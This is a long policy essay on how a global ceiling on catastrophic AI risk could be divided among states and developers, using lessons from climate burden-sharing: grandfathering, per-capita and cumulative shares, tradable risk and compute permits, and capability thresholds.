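State B can meet its limit by copying some of A's existing precautions. If it copies all of them, it has 0.0375% to spare, exactly the amount A lacks. If shares could be traded, A would have to buy that amount from B, paying its rival for having been careless. If the two had been equally careful from the start, each would have received 0.05% and neither would have needed to buy any.

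Grandfathering risk would also give governments a reason to distort the estimates. Each would want high estimates for its own systems before the shares were fixed, and low ones afterwards. A state that got both could receive a large share and appear to use little of it, even if its developers changed nothing. Knight notes that governments have a similar reason to overstate what emissions cuts would cost them. Basing shares on chip counts would at least leave less room for argument.

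### Choosing the base year

Any single base year is somewhat arbitrary. Knight gives the example of a cold country that had a warm winter in the base year, burned less fuel than usual, and was then held to a small allowance through colder years. He would prefer to average each person's emissions over their lifetime. Ives (2025), in *Calculating countries’ fair shares for addressing climate change*, calculates grandfathered shares from emissions as far back as 1850.

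Averaging over several years helps less with AI because the activity grows so fast. If computing power doubled every year, the last year of a three-year base period would account for four-sevenths of the total. One large data centre opening a few months earlier or later could noticeably change a small country's share for the next two decades.

A future base year gives states a reason to increase the measured activity before that year arrives. Suppose two states have the same number of AI chips, and negotiators announce in 2027 that they will divide a 0.1% ceiling between them according to the chips each has in 2029. If neither builds more, each gets 0.05%. If only one doubles its stock, it gets 0.067% and the other gets 0.033%. If both double, each still gets 0.05%, but they have twice as many chips between them. If the ceiling were instead divided by estimated risk, states would have a reason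 to take more risk in the years before any ceiling applied.

Governments would want to increase their AI activity even before an official announcement if they expected an agreement to give larger shares to states with more of it. They would still have this incentive after the first agreement if each renewal used a new base year, because a state that had exceeded its share would then start the next period with a larger one.

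Negotiators can remove the incentive by choosing a year that has already passed, preferably one before anybody took the idea of a ceiling seriously. Governments adopted the Kyoto treaty seven years after its base year. With the same gap, an AI agreement concluded in 2026 would use 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, when the industry barely resembled today's.

Newcomers would fare worse than under Kyoto. Every country burned some fuel in 1990, so even strict grandfathering of carbon would give every country an allowance. A country with no frontier AI in the base year would get zero, however generous the multiplier. If negotiators reserved a fifth of the ceiling for newcomers and divided the rest in proportion to computing power, the United States would get 0.06%, China 0.012% and all other present users 0.008%, leaving 0.02% in reserve. They would still need another rule for dividing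 the reserve.

### Which carbon arguments carry over

The argument from dependence is much weaker for AI than for fossil fuels. A household that heats with gas needs gas this winter, but nobody depends in that way on a model that does not exist yet. Investors in data centres would lose money if their government could no longer permit a planned training run, but the chips could be used for other work, whereas a coal-fired power station cannot run without burning coal.

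Systems already in use are different, because a hospital or a software company may have reorganised its work around one, and withdrawing it suddenly would do real harm. That could justify giving somewhat larger shares for a few years to states whose citizens rely on such systems, but not a larger allowance for training their successors.

Grandfathering might not protect existing activity very well. The Kyoto Protocol required most rich countries to cut emissions by 8%. If AI developers' present plans carried a 10% risk of catastrophe over 20 years, which is well within the range that surveyed experts give, meeting a 0.1% ceiling would require every state to cut its risk by 99%. Each would keep its share of the total but lose nearly all its existing activity. States also couldn't start from present levels and tighten gradually, as climate plans do, because developers would use up the whole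 20-year budget in about ten weeks if the risk were spread evenly over time.

Locke's argument also fits AI poorly. Early AI research did no harm, but it used almost none of the risk budget, so it can support a claim to almost none of it. If the danger comes mainly from the newest and most capable systems, the activity that made the leading states' shares so large also used up the room under the ceiling, whereas Bovens could say of carbon that the inequalities came before the harm. His condition against waste also counts against grandfathering risk, because a developer that took more risk than it needed for the same result wasted what it now claims a right to.

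His comparison between boats and factories is harder to apply to states that arrive late. If they could buy the use of other countries' AI on fair terms, being shut out of frontier development might resemble missing a place on the lake. If frontier AI determines which countries are rich and which can defend themselves, being shut out would resemble being barred from industry. A leading state that demands a large share because AI is vital to its economy and security has more or less conceded that the second comparison is right.

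The need for consent is the argument for grandfathering that becomes stronger with AI. High emitters can ruin a climate agreement by staying out, and defenders of grandfathering say that other countries should offer whatever brings them in. Knight accepts that signing such a deal can be right, but points out that paying protection money can also be right without making the extortion fair. Hold-outs would have even more power over an AI agreement, because two countries have nine-tenths of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' figures, and either could exceed the global ceiling alone.

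But consent doesn't require shares in proportion to activity. A leading state needs only a share large enough that it prefers the agreement to an unrestrained race, in which its rivals would endanger it too. The Kyoto Protocol gave high emitters generous limits, yet the United States signed it and never ratified it. The state in second place can also block an agreement by refusing to join. Dividing the limit by computing power would offer China a fifth of the American share, permanently, when it could expect to catch up by refusing.

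The United States and China seem more likely to agree to a division like the one the space powers used for the contamination limit in the 1960s. Applied to the AI ceiling, it would give them 0.044% each and leave 0.012% for everyone else. The United States would give up about two-fifths of the share it would receive under a division by chip count. In return, it would get a limit on its main rival's risk, which it could not get by increasing its own share.

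## Dividing the ceiling among states by population, past use and need

A division like the space powers' would leave 0.012% for about 79% of the world's people. Governments outside the United States and China would probably answer that their citizens face just as much danger and should count equally. Under equal per-capita shares, a country with a tenth of the world's population would get a tenth of the ceiling, or 0.01%, whether or not it had an AI industry.

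### Equal shares for each person

*Global Warming in an Unequal World* (Agarwal and Narain, 1991) made an early case for dividing the atmosphere this way. Agarwal and Narain worked at the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi and were answering a report in which the World Resources Institute, an American research group, ranked China and India among the five countries most responsible for global warming.

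The dispute was about how to divide credit among countries for the carbon dioxide that oceans and vegetation absorb. They absorbed 17.5 billion of the 31.1 billion tonnes the world emitted each year, and the other 13.6 billion stayed in the air. The institute held each country responsible for a share of what stayed equal to its share of total emissions. In effect, this grandfathered the absorption, because countries that emitted more got more credit. The United States, with 4.7% of the world's people, got credit for 2.5 billion tonnes, and India, with 16.2%, got 0.6 billion.

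Agarwal and Narain instead divided the credit by population, which gave the United States about 0.8 billion tonnes and India 2.8 billion, far more than India emitted. They then distributed the unused credit among countries over their limits, again by population, and blamed each country only for its remaining excess. Both calculations used the same emissions data, but China's share of the blame fell from 6.4% to 0.57%, while that of developed countries rose from 52.6% to 67%, according to India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*.

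Agarwal and Narain also objected to treating the "survival emissions" of subsistence farmers the same as the "luxury emissions" of people with large cars. Equal per-capita shares don't resolve this objection, because each government receives the shares of its whole population and could let its richest citizens use them all.

### Moving gradually to equal shares

Bovens's proposal to start from unequal rights and move steadily towards equal ones is a form of convergence. If the move takes T years, country i's part of the limit in year t is

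(1 − t/T) aᵢ + (t/T) pᵢ

where aᵢ is its part of present activity and pᵢ its part of the world's population.

The United States has about 75% of AI computing power, on the figures used for grandfathering, and 4.2% of the world's people. Suppose the world uses the 0.1% limit evenly over 20 years and national shares converge to population shares over the first ten. The United States would get an average of 39.6% of the risk allowed in the first decade and 4.2% in the second. Its total would be about 0.022%, five times its equal per-capita share.

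The advantage grows if the danger comes early. If holders used the whole ceiling in the first three years, the United States would get 64% of it, and none would be left by the time shares became equal. Convergence is therefore a poor compromise for a technology that may be most dangerous during a short transition.

### Subtracting past use

Equal shares of what remains take no account of who used the rest. In an interview with Multinational Monitor (1994), Agarwal said that countries should share common environmental resources on principles of entitlement and liability. Equal cumulative per-capita shares combine the two by giving each person an equal claim on the whole budget, past and future, and subtracting what the person's country has already used:

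sᵢ = pᵢB + Σ (pᵢₜEₜ − eᵢₜ)

Here B is the remaining budget, Eₜ is what the world emitted in a past year t, and eᵢₜ is what country i emitted that year. The sum covers all past years since a chosen start. Suppose the world has emitted 2,000 tonnes and can emit another 500. A country with a tenth of the population throughout is entitled to 250 tonnes in all. If it has already emitted 300, its remaining share is −50 tonnes.

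*Climate Fairness and Growth* (Hale, Halling and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to 162 countries. The working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, counts emissions from 1850 and uses a remaining budget of 500 billion tonnes, which gives a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. It also discounts past emissions by 2% a year, because early industries had worse technology and some of the gas has since left the air. At that rate, a tonne emitted a century ago counts for about a seventh of a tonne emitted now. Most advanced economies still have strongly negative shares, while most poorer countries have some budget left.

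Hale and colleagues then asked whether the unused shares could make up for the deficits if poorer countries reached the present income of advanced economies by 2050. The unused shares came to 180 billion tonnes, only 17% of the combined shortfall of 1,073 billion. About a quarter of that shortfall, 282 billion tonnes, was historical debt in the form of negative shares. The rest was what developing countries would need beyond their own shares to reach that income. If technology transfer let every country immediately adopt the cleaner growth pattern of advanced economies, which Hale and colleagues call implausible, the unused shares would cover 38% of the shortfall. With a 50% chance of staying below 2°C instead, they would cover 82% without the transfer and 157% with it.

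Negative shares can also lead the world to exceed its emissions budget. If one country's share is −50 tonnes, the other shares must add up to 50 tonnes more than the remaining budget. If the other countries use their full shares, the first country must remove 50 tonnes from the air to keep the world within the budget, because merely stopping its own emissions would not be enough.

### How far the answer depends on the method

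Li, Pelz and colleagues (2025), in *A principle-based framework to determine countries' fair warming contributions to the Paris Agreement*, tested several versions of the cumulative rule and included other greenhouse gases. Depending on the version, 84 to 90 countries had used up their shares for 1.5°C by 2021. The results depended most on the year from which past emissions were counted. Counting from 1850 covers the whole industrial period, while counting from 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first report, excludes emissions from before governments clearly knew the danger and so gives the early industrial countries smaller debts.

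The next most important choice was which principles of fairness to combine and how to measure them. Li and colleagues reduced the shares of countries that could better afford to cut emissions. They measured this by income per person in one version and by the interest rate on government bonds in another. The bond measure gave smaller shares to China, India and Indonesia, because lenders considered their governments relatively safe, and larger shares to Russia, Iran and Brazil. A version that penalised countries for past sales of fossil fuels cut the shares of Britain and Norway, but also those of Angola and Timor-Leste.

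Adjusting for ability to pay can make a large difference. Pelz and colleagues calculated that by 2023 the European Union had exceeded its equal cumulative per-capita share, counted from 1990, by 35.7 billion tonnes. When they reduced the share because the EU is rich, the excess grew to 86.1 billion tonnes.

Li and colleagues warn that countries may pick whichever method requires least of them. Old industrial powers might prefer a late start year, for example, and India might stress poverty and population. In *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, Dekker, Hof and colleagues (2025) found that such moral choices strongly affect national allowances in the short run, while the temperature target and the treatment of other gases matter more in the long run. They estimate that countries would have to spend between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion on emissions cuts abroad in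 2030.

### What courts have said about fair shares

Courts have required governments to justify their efforts without specifying their shares. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a group of older Swiss women in a case about their government's climate policy. The court found that Switzerland had failed, among other things, to set a national limit on emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, but it did not calculate the limit itself.

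The International Court of Justice (2025) held, in an advisory opinion on states' obligations under climate law, that governments do not have complete freedom over their pledges under the Paris Agreement. Each pledge must show the highest ambition the country can manage, and together the pledges must be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C. How much a court should expect of a country depends partly on its past emissions and level of development.

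The opinion provides no formula. It uses differences in responsibility and capability to interpret existing rules, not to create new duties. It also does not apply the polluter-pays principle, because states have not accepted it among themselves except where a treaty says so. Dividing responsibility for harm would require a separate assessment in each case.

Bruekers (2025) argues in *Equity in the International Court of Justice's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* that the judges left the practical effect of fairness unclear. They described differentiated responsibility as one form of equity, a general legal idea of justice. Vice-President Sebutinde objected that this played down the importance of differentiated responsibility. Geography helped the court decide what was equitable in earlier disputes over sea borders, but there is no similar guide for climate change.

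If states agreed on an AI ceiling but let each government declare its own share, a court could follow the same reasoning and require the shares to total no more than 0.1%. But it would have little basis for deciding which states should reduce their shares if the total were higher. Judging responsibility case by case after a catastrophe would also be too late, so negotiators would need to write each state's share into the treaty.

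### Subtracting past AI risk

Subtracting a state's past use from its share is harder to justify for AI risk than for carbon. Past carbon emissions stay in the atmosphere and reduce what other states can emit, whereas most past AI risks that didn't end in catastrophe leave nothing behind that reduces what other states can use. Counting the risks a state takes during an agreement holds its government to the ceiling it promised to keep, but that reason doesn't cover risks taken before the agreement, when the government had made no such promise.

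The case for subtracting past risk from a state's share would have to rest on fairness. Developers exposed the whole world to that risk without asking, and their countries kept most of the resulting wealth and expertise. Developers also have less excuse to claim ignorance than early coal users did, since the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction in 2023.

The start year would also matter less than it does for carbon. The International Court of Justice cites an estimate that 58% of greenhouse gas emissions between the start of industrialisation and 2019 came before 1990. If AI risk had doubled every year up to 2026, a sixteenth of the total would have come before 2023.

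Even a small past risk would make the leading country's share negative. If past risk was proportional to present computing power, the United States would have a negative share of the 0.1% ceiling once the world's past risk exceeded about 0.006%. If past risk was 0.05%, its share would be −0.031%, and the other countries' shares would add up to 0.131%. A country cannot remove past risk as it might remove carbon from the air, so even if the United States closed its entire AI industry, the others could exceed the ceiling by almost a third while staying within their shares.

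Negotiators would have to scale the positive shares back to 0.1% and settle the debt another way, perhaps with money or free safety technology. They would also need estimates of risks that nobody measured at the time. A payment based on past profits from AI would avoid that problem, since companies kept accounts.

### Four divisions of the same ceiling

The table divides the 0.1% by current computing power, population, expected benefit and number of states. The figure in brackets is each holder's share of the world total, used in the calculation.

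| Holder | Computing power | Population | Expected benefit | Equal per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.0750% (75%) | 0.0042% (4.2%) | 0.0260% (26%) | 0.0005% (1 of 193) |
| China | 0.0150% (15%) | 0.0172% (17.2%) | 0.0170% (17%) | 0.0005% (1 of 193) |
| European Union | 0.0050% (5%) | 0.0055% (5.5%) | 0.0180% (18%) | 0.0140% (27 of 193) |
| India | 0.0010% (1%) | 0.0178% (17.8%) | 0.0040% (4%) | 0.0005% (1 of 193) |
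| Rest of the world | 0.0040% (4%) | 0.0553% (55.3%) | 0.0350% (35%) | 0.0845% (163 of 193) |

The computing figures for the United States and China come from Pilz and colleagues. The split of the remaining 10% is assumed for this example. Population and economic output are approximate figures for 2025, and the number of states is the number of United Nations members. The expected benefit figures rest on the assumption that AI raises output by the same percentage everywhere, so each holder's benefit is proportional to the present size of its economy.

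Dividing the ceiling by computing power would give the United States a share 18 times as large as dividing it by population, and about 145 times as large as giving every state an equal share. A single company at the 1% monthly cap in the AI Futures Project's example would use up the American population-based share in three hours. The United States would almost certainly refuse that share unless it could buy more.

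China gets between 0.015% and 0.017% under three of the four rules, so its own share gives it little reason to prefer one of those three. Its share relative to the United States varies widely, from a fifth of the American share under the computing power rule to four times as much under the population rule. If Chinese negotiators cared mainly about the American allowance, they would join India in arguing for equal shares per person.

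Giving every state an equal share would be consistent with the legal equality of states, but Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get as much as India. The European Union would get 27 shares, and a country that split in two would double its allowance.

The expected-benefit column depends on counting benefits in dollars. A 10% rise in income is worth $8,000 to someone who earns $80,000 and $200 to someone who earns $2,000. Economists often assume that equal percentage rises add equally to people's welfare, in which case everybody gains the same amount from AI and the benefit column becomes identical to the population column. With the higher risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 that Growiec and Prettner favour, extra income loses value faster as income rises. The poor then gain more than the rich, and India's share would exceed its share of the population. A rich country and a poor one could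 therefore both accept a division by benefit and still disagree about the shares.

Dividing by need and capability would generally favour poorer countries too. A country with few doctors may need medical AI more than one with many, and a rich country can better afford safeguards that let it do the same work at less risk. But a health ministry needs a working system rather than permission to build a dangerous one, so need supports a claim to AI's products much more clearly than a claim to a share of the risk budget.

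### Equal rights to impose risk or be protected from it

Dividing carbon equally starts from the fact that nature can absorb some of it harmlessly. But nature has no way of absorbing CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, so Agarwal and Narain calculated no permissible share for any country and proposed that nobody be allowed to make them.

AI risk is closer to CFCs in this respect. No part of the 0.1% is harmless, and a share permits its holder to endanger everyone, including people in countries that have no AI industry. Equality could therefore mean an equal right to impose risk or an equal right to be protected from it.

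An equal right to impose risk makes sense where people endanger one another and all benefit. Each driver, for example, endangers other road users and accepts a similar danger in return for being able to drive. Equal per-capita shares would extend this reasoning to AI, but few countries can train the most capable systems, so the exchange would be unequal in practice. A farmer in Malawi would carry the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in California, but Malawi could not use its share to build such a system.

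An equal right to protection gives no basis for dividing the ceiling among states. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person faces a 0.1% risk whether the United States gets 75% of the ceiling or 4%, and only lowering the total would make anyone safer. For catastrophes that kill hundreds or thousands, protection also depends on where people live and how good their hospitals are, so negotiators would need to limit the risk to each population as well as the risk each state creates.

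This right might give every state a veto over the ceiling. People can normally refuse a serious danger that others would impose on them for profit. But if all 193 states had vetoes, one government could block a medical system that would save millions of lives, or demand a great deal in return for its consent. If every person had a veto, no risk would be allowed. Requiring approval from a large majority of states that also represented most of the world's people would be more workable, but it would expose the minority to the risk without their consent.

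Compensation would have to come in advance, because extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it. Suppose the agreement values each life at $1 million, wherever the person lives. A 0.001% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 82,000 expected deaths, so a developer would owe $82 billion for a system with that risk. If holders used the whole ceiling over 20 years, they would pay about $410 billion a year, or $50 for each person on Earth. Valuing lives by what people could afford to pay for safety would make the bill smaller, but only by putting a lower price on poor people's lives.

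The third consequence could be a lower ceiling. Growiec and Prettner's planner weighs the risk against the gains to humanity as a whole. Under their formula, the highest acceptable risk for a country that would gain nothing is zero. Its government would have a reason to accept a 0.1% risk only if it received money or some of AI's benefits. A leading state that wants a higher ceiling would therefore have to share more of what AI produces, whatever rule it favoured for dividing the risk.

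### Shares that most countries could not use

Under equal per-capita shares, countries other than the United States and China would hold 0.0786 percentage points of the 0.1% ceiling. Most of them could not use their shares for frontier AI for years, but they could sell the shares, retire them or exchange them for access to AI.

Agarwal and Narain wanted a global system of tradeable permits for greenhouse gases, and a similar market would give poor countries an income from their shares of the risk budget. But the money would go to governments, while their citizens would still bear the risk. A ruler could sell 20 years' allowance and spend the money before leaving office. A buyer with an army or a large aid budget could also pressure a weak seller. Limiting how much of its share a government could sell in one year would do more to curb sales of future allowances than to protect weak sellers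 from pressure.

Even with a market, developers could not buy enough shares to keep their present plans. If those plans carried a 10% risk, the unused 0.0786% would cover less than 1% of the gap. Shares could become very expensive, which would help sellers but also increase the reward for hiding risk.

A government would retire a share by cancelling it so that nobody could use it. If every country except the United States and China retired half its share, the ceiling would fall to about 0.061%. Retiring shares would work like a population-weighted vote on the size of the ceiling, in which no single government could lower it to zero. India, for example, could lower it by at most 0.0178 percentage points.

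Governments would probably cancel too little of their shares, because a country that cancels gives up all the money from a sale while the safety benefit is spread across the world. If each life is valued at $1 million, cancelling a 0.001% risk would be worth $82 billion to the world but only about $15 billion to Indians. If a developer offered $20 billion for that share, India would gain by selling, even though the sale would leave the world worse off. To prevent the sale, other countries would have to pay India to cancel the share, or agree on a lower ceiling from the start.

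Exchanging shares for access comes closest to meeting the needs of countries without an AI industry. India might transfer 0.01% to the United States for the right to use American systems on the same terms as American customers. The deal would be worth little unless the systems worked in Indian languages and ran on computers that Indian hospitals and schools could afford. Wider use could create new opportunities for misuse, and assessors would have to deduct that risk from someone's share.

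India, as the seller, would depend on a promise of access that might have to last 20 years, and a later American government could cut off that access during a dispute. India could protect itself by transferring the 0.01% in yearly instalments of 0.0005%, each conditional on continued access. An American developer that needed a large risk allowance at once would want the whole transfer on signing, but India would then have nothing left to withhold if access ended.

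## Passing national shares down to developers and systems

Once a government has a share, it has to work out which systems count against that share. Suppose a company based in France trains a model in Norwegian data centres and sells it mostly to customers in Brazil. Assessors put the model's total risk at 0.001%. France, Norway and Brazil could each argue that this risk should count against one of the other countries' shares.

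### Whose share a system uses up

Climate negotiators have the same problem with a steel mill that exports most of its steel. Steininger (2025), in *Carbon budget allocation at local scale*, distinguishes two ways of counting. Production-based accounts assign emissions to the territory where they occur, which is how countries report them under the UN climate convention. Consumption-based accounts follow a product's supply chain and assign all of its emissions to the final consumer, wherever the factories are. An AI agreement could also go by the location of the developer's headquarters. If 60% of the model's use is in Brazil and 40% in France, the debits are:

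| Rule | France | Norway | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the computers (production) | 0 | 0.001% | 0 |
| Location of the users (consumption) | 0.0004% | 0 | 0.0006% |
| Location of the headquarters | 0.001% | 0 | 0 |

Every state has to use the same rule to decide which models count against its share. If France counted only models run on computers on its soil and Norway counted only those of companies with Norwegian headquarters, a French company's model run on computers in Norway would count against neither country's share.

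Production-based debits are the easiest to check, because data centres are hard to hide. But Norway might know little about what a foreign tenant was training, and developers could move their training to whichever country had allowance to spare. The total stays within the ceiling if the new host deducts the full risk, but a host outside the agreement would deduct nothing. Moving also lets developers choose their assessors, and they would probably prefer lenient ones.

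Consumption-based debits, which charge risk to the country where a system is used, would suit countries that hold large shares but have no AI industry. Under equal per-capita shares, India could use its allowance by running foreign systems in its hospitals and offices, without having to sell any of it. However, much of the danger can arise before a model has any customers, and a country that later uses the model, such as Brazil, cannot stop a training run in Norway. When a developer keeps a model for its own research, it is the final consumer, so the debit falls on its home country anyway.

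Deducting from the share of the state where a developer is headquartered places the responsibility on the government that can most easily inspect the developer and order it to stop. A company could move its head office or train through a foreign subsidiary, so the rule should depend on who actually controls the decision to train. Host countries could help by refusing any large training run until the developer proved that its home state had made the deduction. A host such as Norway would then provide a second check without losing any of its own share.

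### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people and companies can run the model, and none of them holds a share. Some will remove its safeguards or train it further. The publisher is the last party that could have prevented all of this, so its share should cover the risk from everything that users could foreseeably do with the model. If a company later does a lot more training on the model, the risk it adds should be counted separately against that company.

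Publishing a model's weights therefore uses much more of a developer's share than selling access does. Suppose a model creates a risk of 0.00005% for each year that people can use it. A developer that sells access for two years and then withdraws the model counts a risk of 0.0001% against its share. If it publishes the weights and the copies stay dangerous for 20 years, it counts 0.001%, ten times as much, all on the day of publication.

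The estimate may also turn out to be too low. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argues against regulating models one by one, because the capabilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. A published model could therefore become more dangerous years later, when someone builds better software for it. The developer of a closed model could then restrict access, but a developer that had published its model could only surrender more of its share. If that developer had gone bankrupt, its home state would have to cover the difference.

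### Dividing one country's share

A team at the University of Graz, led by Steininger, developed a method for dividing national carbon budgets among regions and tested it on the European Union. For consumption, the team proposes equal amounts per person, adjusted for basic needs, historical responsibility and benefits from past emissions. For production, it starts from each region's committed emissions, meaning what existing factories and power stations will emit over the rest of their lives. If these commitments exceed the national budget, each region gets a share in proportion to its commitments. Otherwise, the regions divide the budget equally per person.

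The production rule is meant to give regions with different industries an equal chance of making the transition. But the switch between its two halves can give a region less when the national budget is larger. For example, if an industrial region has commitments of 60 tonnes and another region with the same population has commitments of 30, the rule as Steininger states it gives the industrial region about 53 tonnes from a national budget of 80, but only 50 from a budget of 100.

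The future risk from models that developers have already published is the closest thing in AI to committed emissions. Dividing a national share in proportion to this risk would reward whichever developer had published the most dangerous models. A government would do better to deduct the committed risk before dividing the share. If a country has a share of 0.02% and its published models will use up 0.004%, it has 0.016% left for new systems.

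Emissions trading provides several ways to hand out the rest. According to Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, the EU, China, California and South Korea all give permits away free, mainly to stop companies from moving somewhere with weaker rules. The most common method is benchmarking, which gives company i

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

permits, where Oᵢ is its output, B is the amount of pollution that an efficient company would cause per unit of output, and Cᵢ is an adjustment that is often 1. With a benchmark of 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, a mill that makes a million tonnes gets 1.5 million permits. If it emits only 1.2 million tonnes, it can sell the other 300,000 permits.

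Unlike grandfathering, which rewards careless developers, a benchmark for AI would reward careful ones. But the formula doesn't cap the total number of permits. If demand for AI grew tenfold, the permits would too, so the government would have to scale down every developer's allocation to fit within the national share. It would also need a measure of useful output, which a model still in training doesn't have.

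Regulators can easily hand out too many free permits, because every company has a reason to exaggerate what it needs. Joel Christoph notes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) that European regulators tightened their emissions cap after an early surplus of permits, and that the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47%. If regulators issued too many permits for AI risk, a catastrophe could happen before anyone corrected the mistake.

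A government that auctions risk permits to developers can use the money to compensate the people it exposes to danger. A developer whose systems carry less risk needs fewer permits for the same work, so it can afford to bid more for each. The richest developer could also buy permits just to keep them from its rivals, which is a good reason to limit how many permits any one developer can hold.

Approving applications first come, first served needs no formula or bidding, but it would encourage developers to race, which makes each system more dangerous. In a country with a share of 0.016%, developers would apply before they were ready and could use up 20 years' allowance in the first few years.

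Under any of these methods, newcomers need a reserve with clearer rules than the space powers set for their own newcomer reserve. A government might hold back a tenth of its 0.016% and auction 0.00008% of risk each year to companies that have never had a share. It would have to check who owned the bidders, or existing developers would set up subsidiaries to claim the reserve. Any unsold part could stay in reserve for later years.

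Yearly auctions with a reserve and a limit on holdings seem the best of these options, because they reward neither past risk-taking nor haste. They still depend on accurate risk estimates, since a developer can also outbid the others if assessors underestimate its risk.

### Permits for computing power

Governments could avoid some of this difficulty by allocating something they can count. Christoph proposes capping the total computing power for high-stakes training runs, which the regulator would divide into tradable permits. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing.

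Suppose the regulator counts in units of 10²⁶ calculations, the size of training run that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as a standard trigger for extra scrutiny. It issues 60 permits for the year, and two developers each plan to use 20 units:

| | Computing | Multiplier | Permits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, strong safeguards | 20 units | 0.5 | 10 |
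| Developer B, weak safeguards | 20 units | 2 | 40 |
| B after improving its safeguards | 20 units | 1 | 20 |

If permits sell for $30 million each, B saves $600 million by halving its multiplier, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on safeguards. Christoph would enforce the system with random audits and rising penalties, and spend part of the auction revenue on auditors and safety work in countries that lack them.

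With the multiplier, the regulator no longer controls the total amount of computing. Sixty permits cover 120 units if every developer has a multiplier of 0.5, but only 30 units if every developer has a multiplier of 2. Letting the total vary makes sense if the aim is to limit risk, but the regulator would have to decide how much probability each permit represents. A country whose share is 0.02% over 20 years has 0.001% a year, so each of the 60 permits would represent about one in six million, and A's training run would use 1.7 in a million.

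Those figures are right only if risk rises in proportion to computing power. If risk rose with the square of a run's size, one run of 40 units would be twice as dangerous as two runs of 20 combined, but would need the same number of permits if all three had the same multiplier. Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm, and warns that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold for high-stakes runs. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute thresholds to identify models that might be risky and need a closer look, which is much easier than measuring the risk.

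Bornstein and Bedi also want tradable permits for AI, but their goals are to cut energy use and help small companies and universities compete. Their permits would limit the electricity companies use to answer customers' requests, and they would allocate the permits for free by benchmarking. They would exempt training because they think a cap on all computing would be harsh and damage research.

In their model, a company gains from extra computing at a diminishing rate set by k, and pays a for each unit. A permit price of b per unit reduces the computing it chooses from

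(k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, computing falls from 10 units to 5. The number of free permits doesn't appear in either expression. The whole reduction comes from the price, which is an input to the model, so the proof doesn't show how tight a cap would have to be to achieve it.

The scheme would miss most of what matters for limiting catastrophic risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. The cap also limits watts, so a company that halved the electricity per calculation could do twice as many calculations with the same permits.

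The opposite approach is to limit computing for research that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power and then shift it away from such research. In their example, a developer starts with 64% of its computing power in this research. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. However, a percentage limit still lets capability research grow as total computing power grows. If that total doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a developer cut from 64% to 15% would return to its original amount of capability research in just over a year.

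### When trade preserves the total

When one factory sells another the right to emit a tonne of carbon, global emissions stay the same. Trading risk allowances keeps total risk the same only if the units of risk can be added together and assessors measure the buyer's and seller's risk equally well.

Suppose developers A, B and C would each create a 0.02% risk alone. A and B don't affect each other, but C's system could combine with B's to cause disasters that neither could cause alone, adding another 0.02%. A and B are operating, each with a permit for 0.02%. If A closes and sells its permit to C, the permits still total 0.04%, but the risk rises to 0.06%. To prevent this, assessors would have to judge a trade by the buyer's effect on everyone still operating, and approve it only if all the new debits fitted within the permits.

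Unequal estimates could do more harm. For example, A and B might both plan training runs that each have a true risk of 0.001% and are each worth $1 billion to the developer. A's assessor estimates the risk correctly, but B's assessor puts it at 0.0001%. B then needs a tenth as many permits per run and can pay up to ten times as much for each permit, so A sells its permits to B. B can use the permits A needed for one run to do ten, which raises the true risk from 0.001% to 0.01%.

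This problem would remain even if assessors were right on average, because some developers would still get low estimates by chance and the market would move permits towards them. But if every estimate were exactly half the true risk, trade would not add to the total risk, although that total would already be twice what governments believed.

A government could require buyers to use the higher of two independent risk estimates, or make a developer with weaker evidence surrender two permits for each one it would otherwise need. Until assessors have a record of agreeing with one another, it would be safer to allow trade only between developers that the same assessors have judged by the same method, though this would rule out most trade between rival states.

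### From a developer's share to a system's limits

A developer with a share of the risk limit still needs to turn it into rules that its engineers can follow. Campos and colleagues would let the developer divide its share among capabilities. For each capability, they suggest two thresholds, a level of ability on a test and the level of protection that the developer must have in place when a model reaches that ability. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

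The budget, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. Suppose ten developers divide the 0.1% equally, which gives each five in a million a year, and one of them allots two in a million to cyberattacks. Its experts think a new model would carry a cyber risk of 100 in a million without safeguards, so the safeguards would have to remove 98% of the risk. If the best available safeguards remove 95%, they leave five in a million, and the developer has to either stop until it has better ones or settle for a less capable model, with a risk before safeguards of no more than 40 in a million. Campos and colleagues expect that developers will usually have to limit capability, because they have few safeguards to choose from against the worst risks.

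They admit it is still hard to link test scores to probabilities. Capabilities also don't develop separately. Training a model to write better code may also make it better at hacking and AI research, and the developer's budget has to cover all three.

The budget should also cover training and internal use. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer could lose control of a model while still training it. Aircraft, by contrast, endanger passengers only once they fly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of running one. The first depends on how far the model's abilities advance, and the second builds up month by month. Developing more slowly leaves the danger from training unchanged and adds months of danger from running models.

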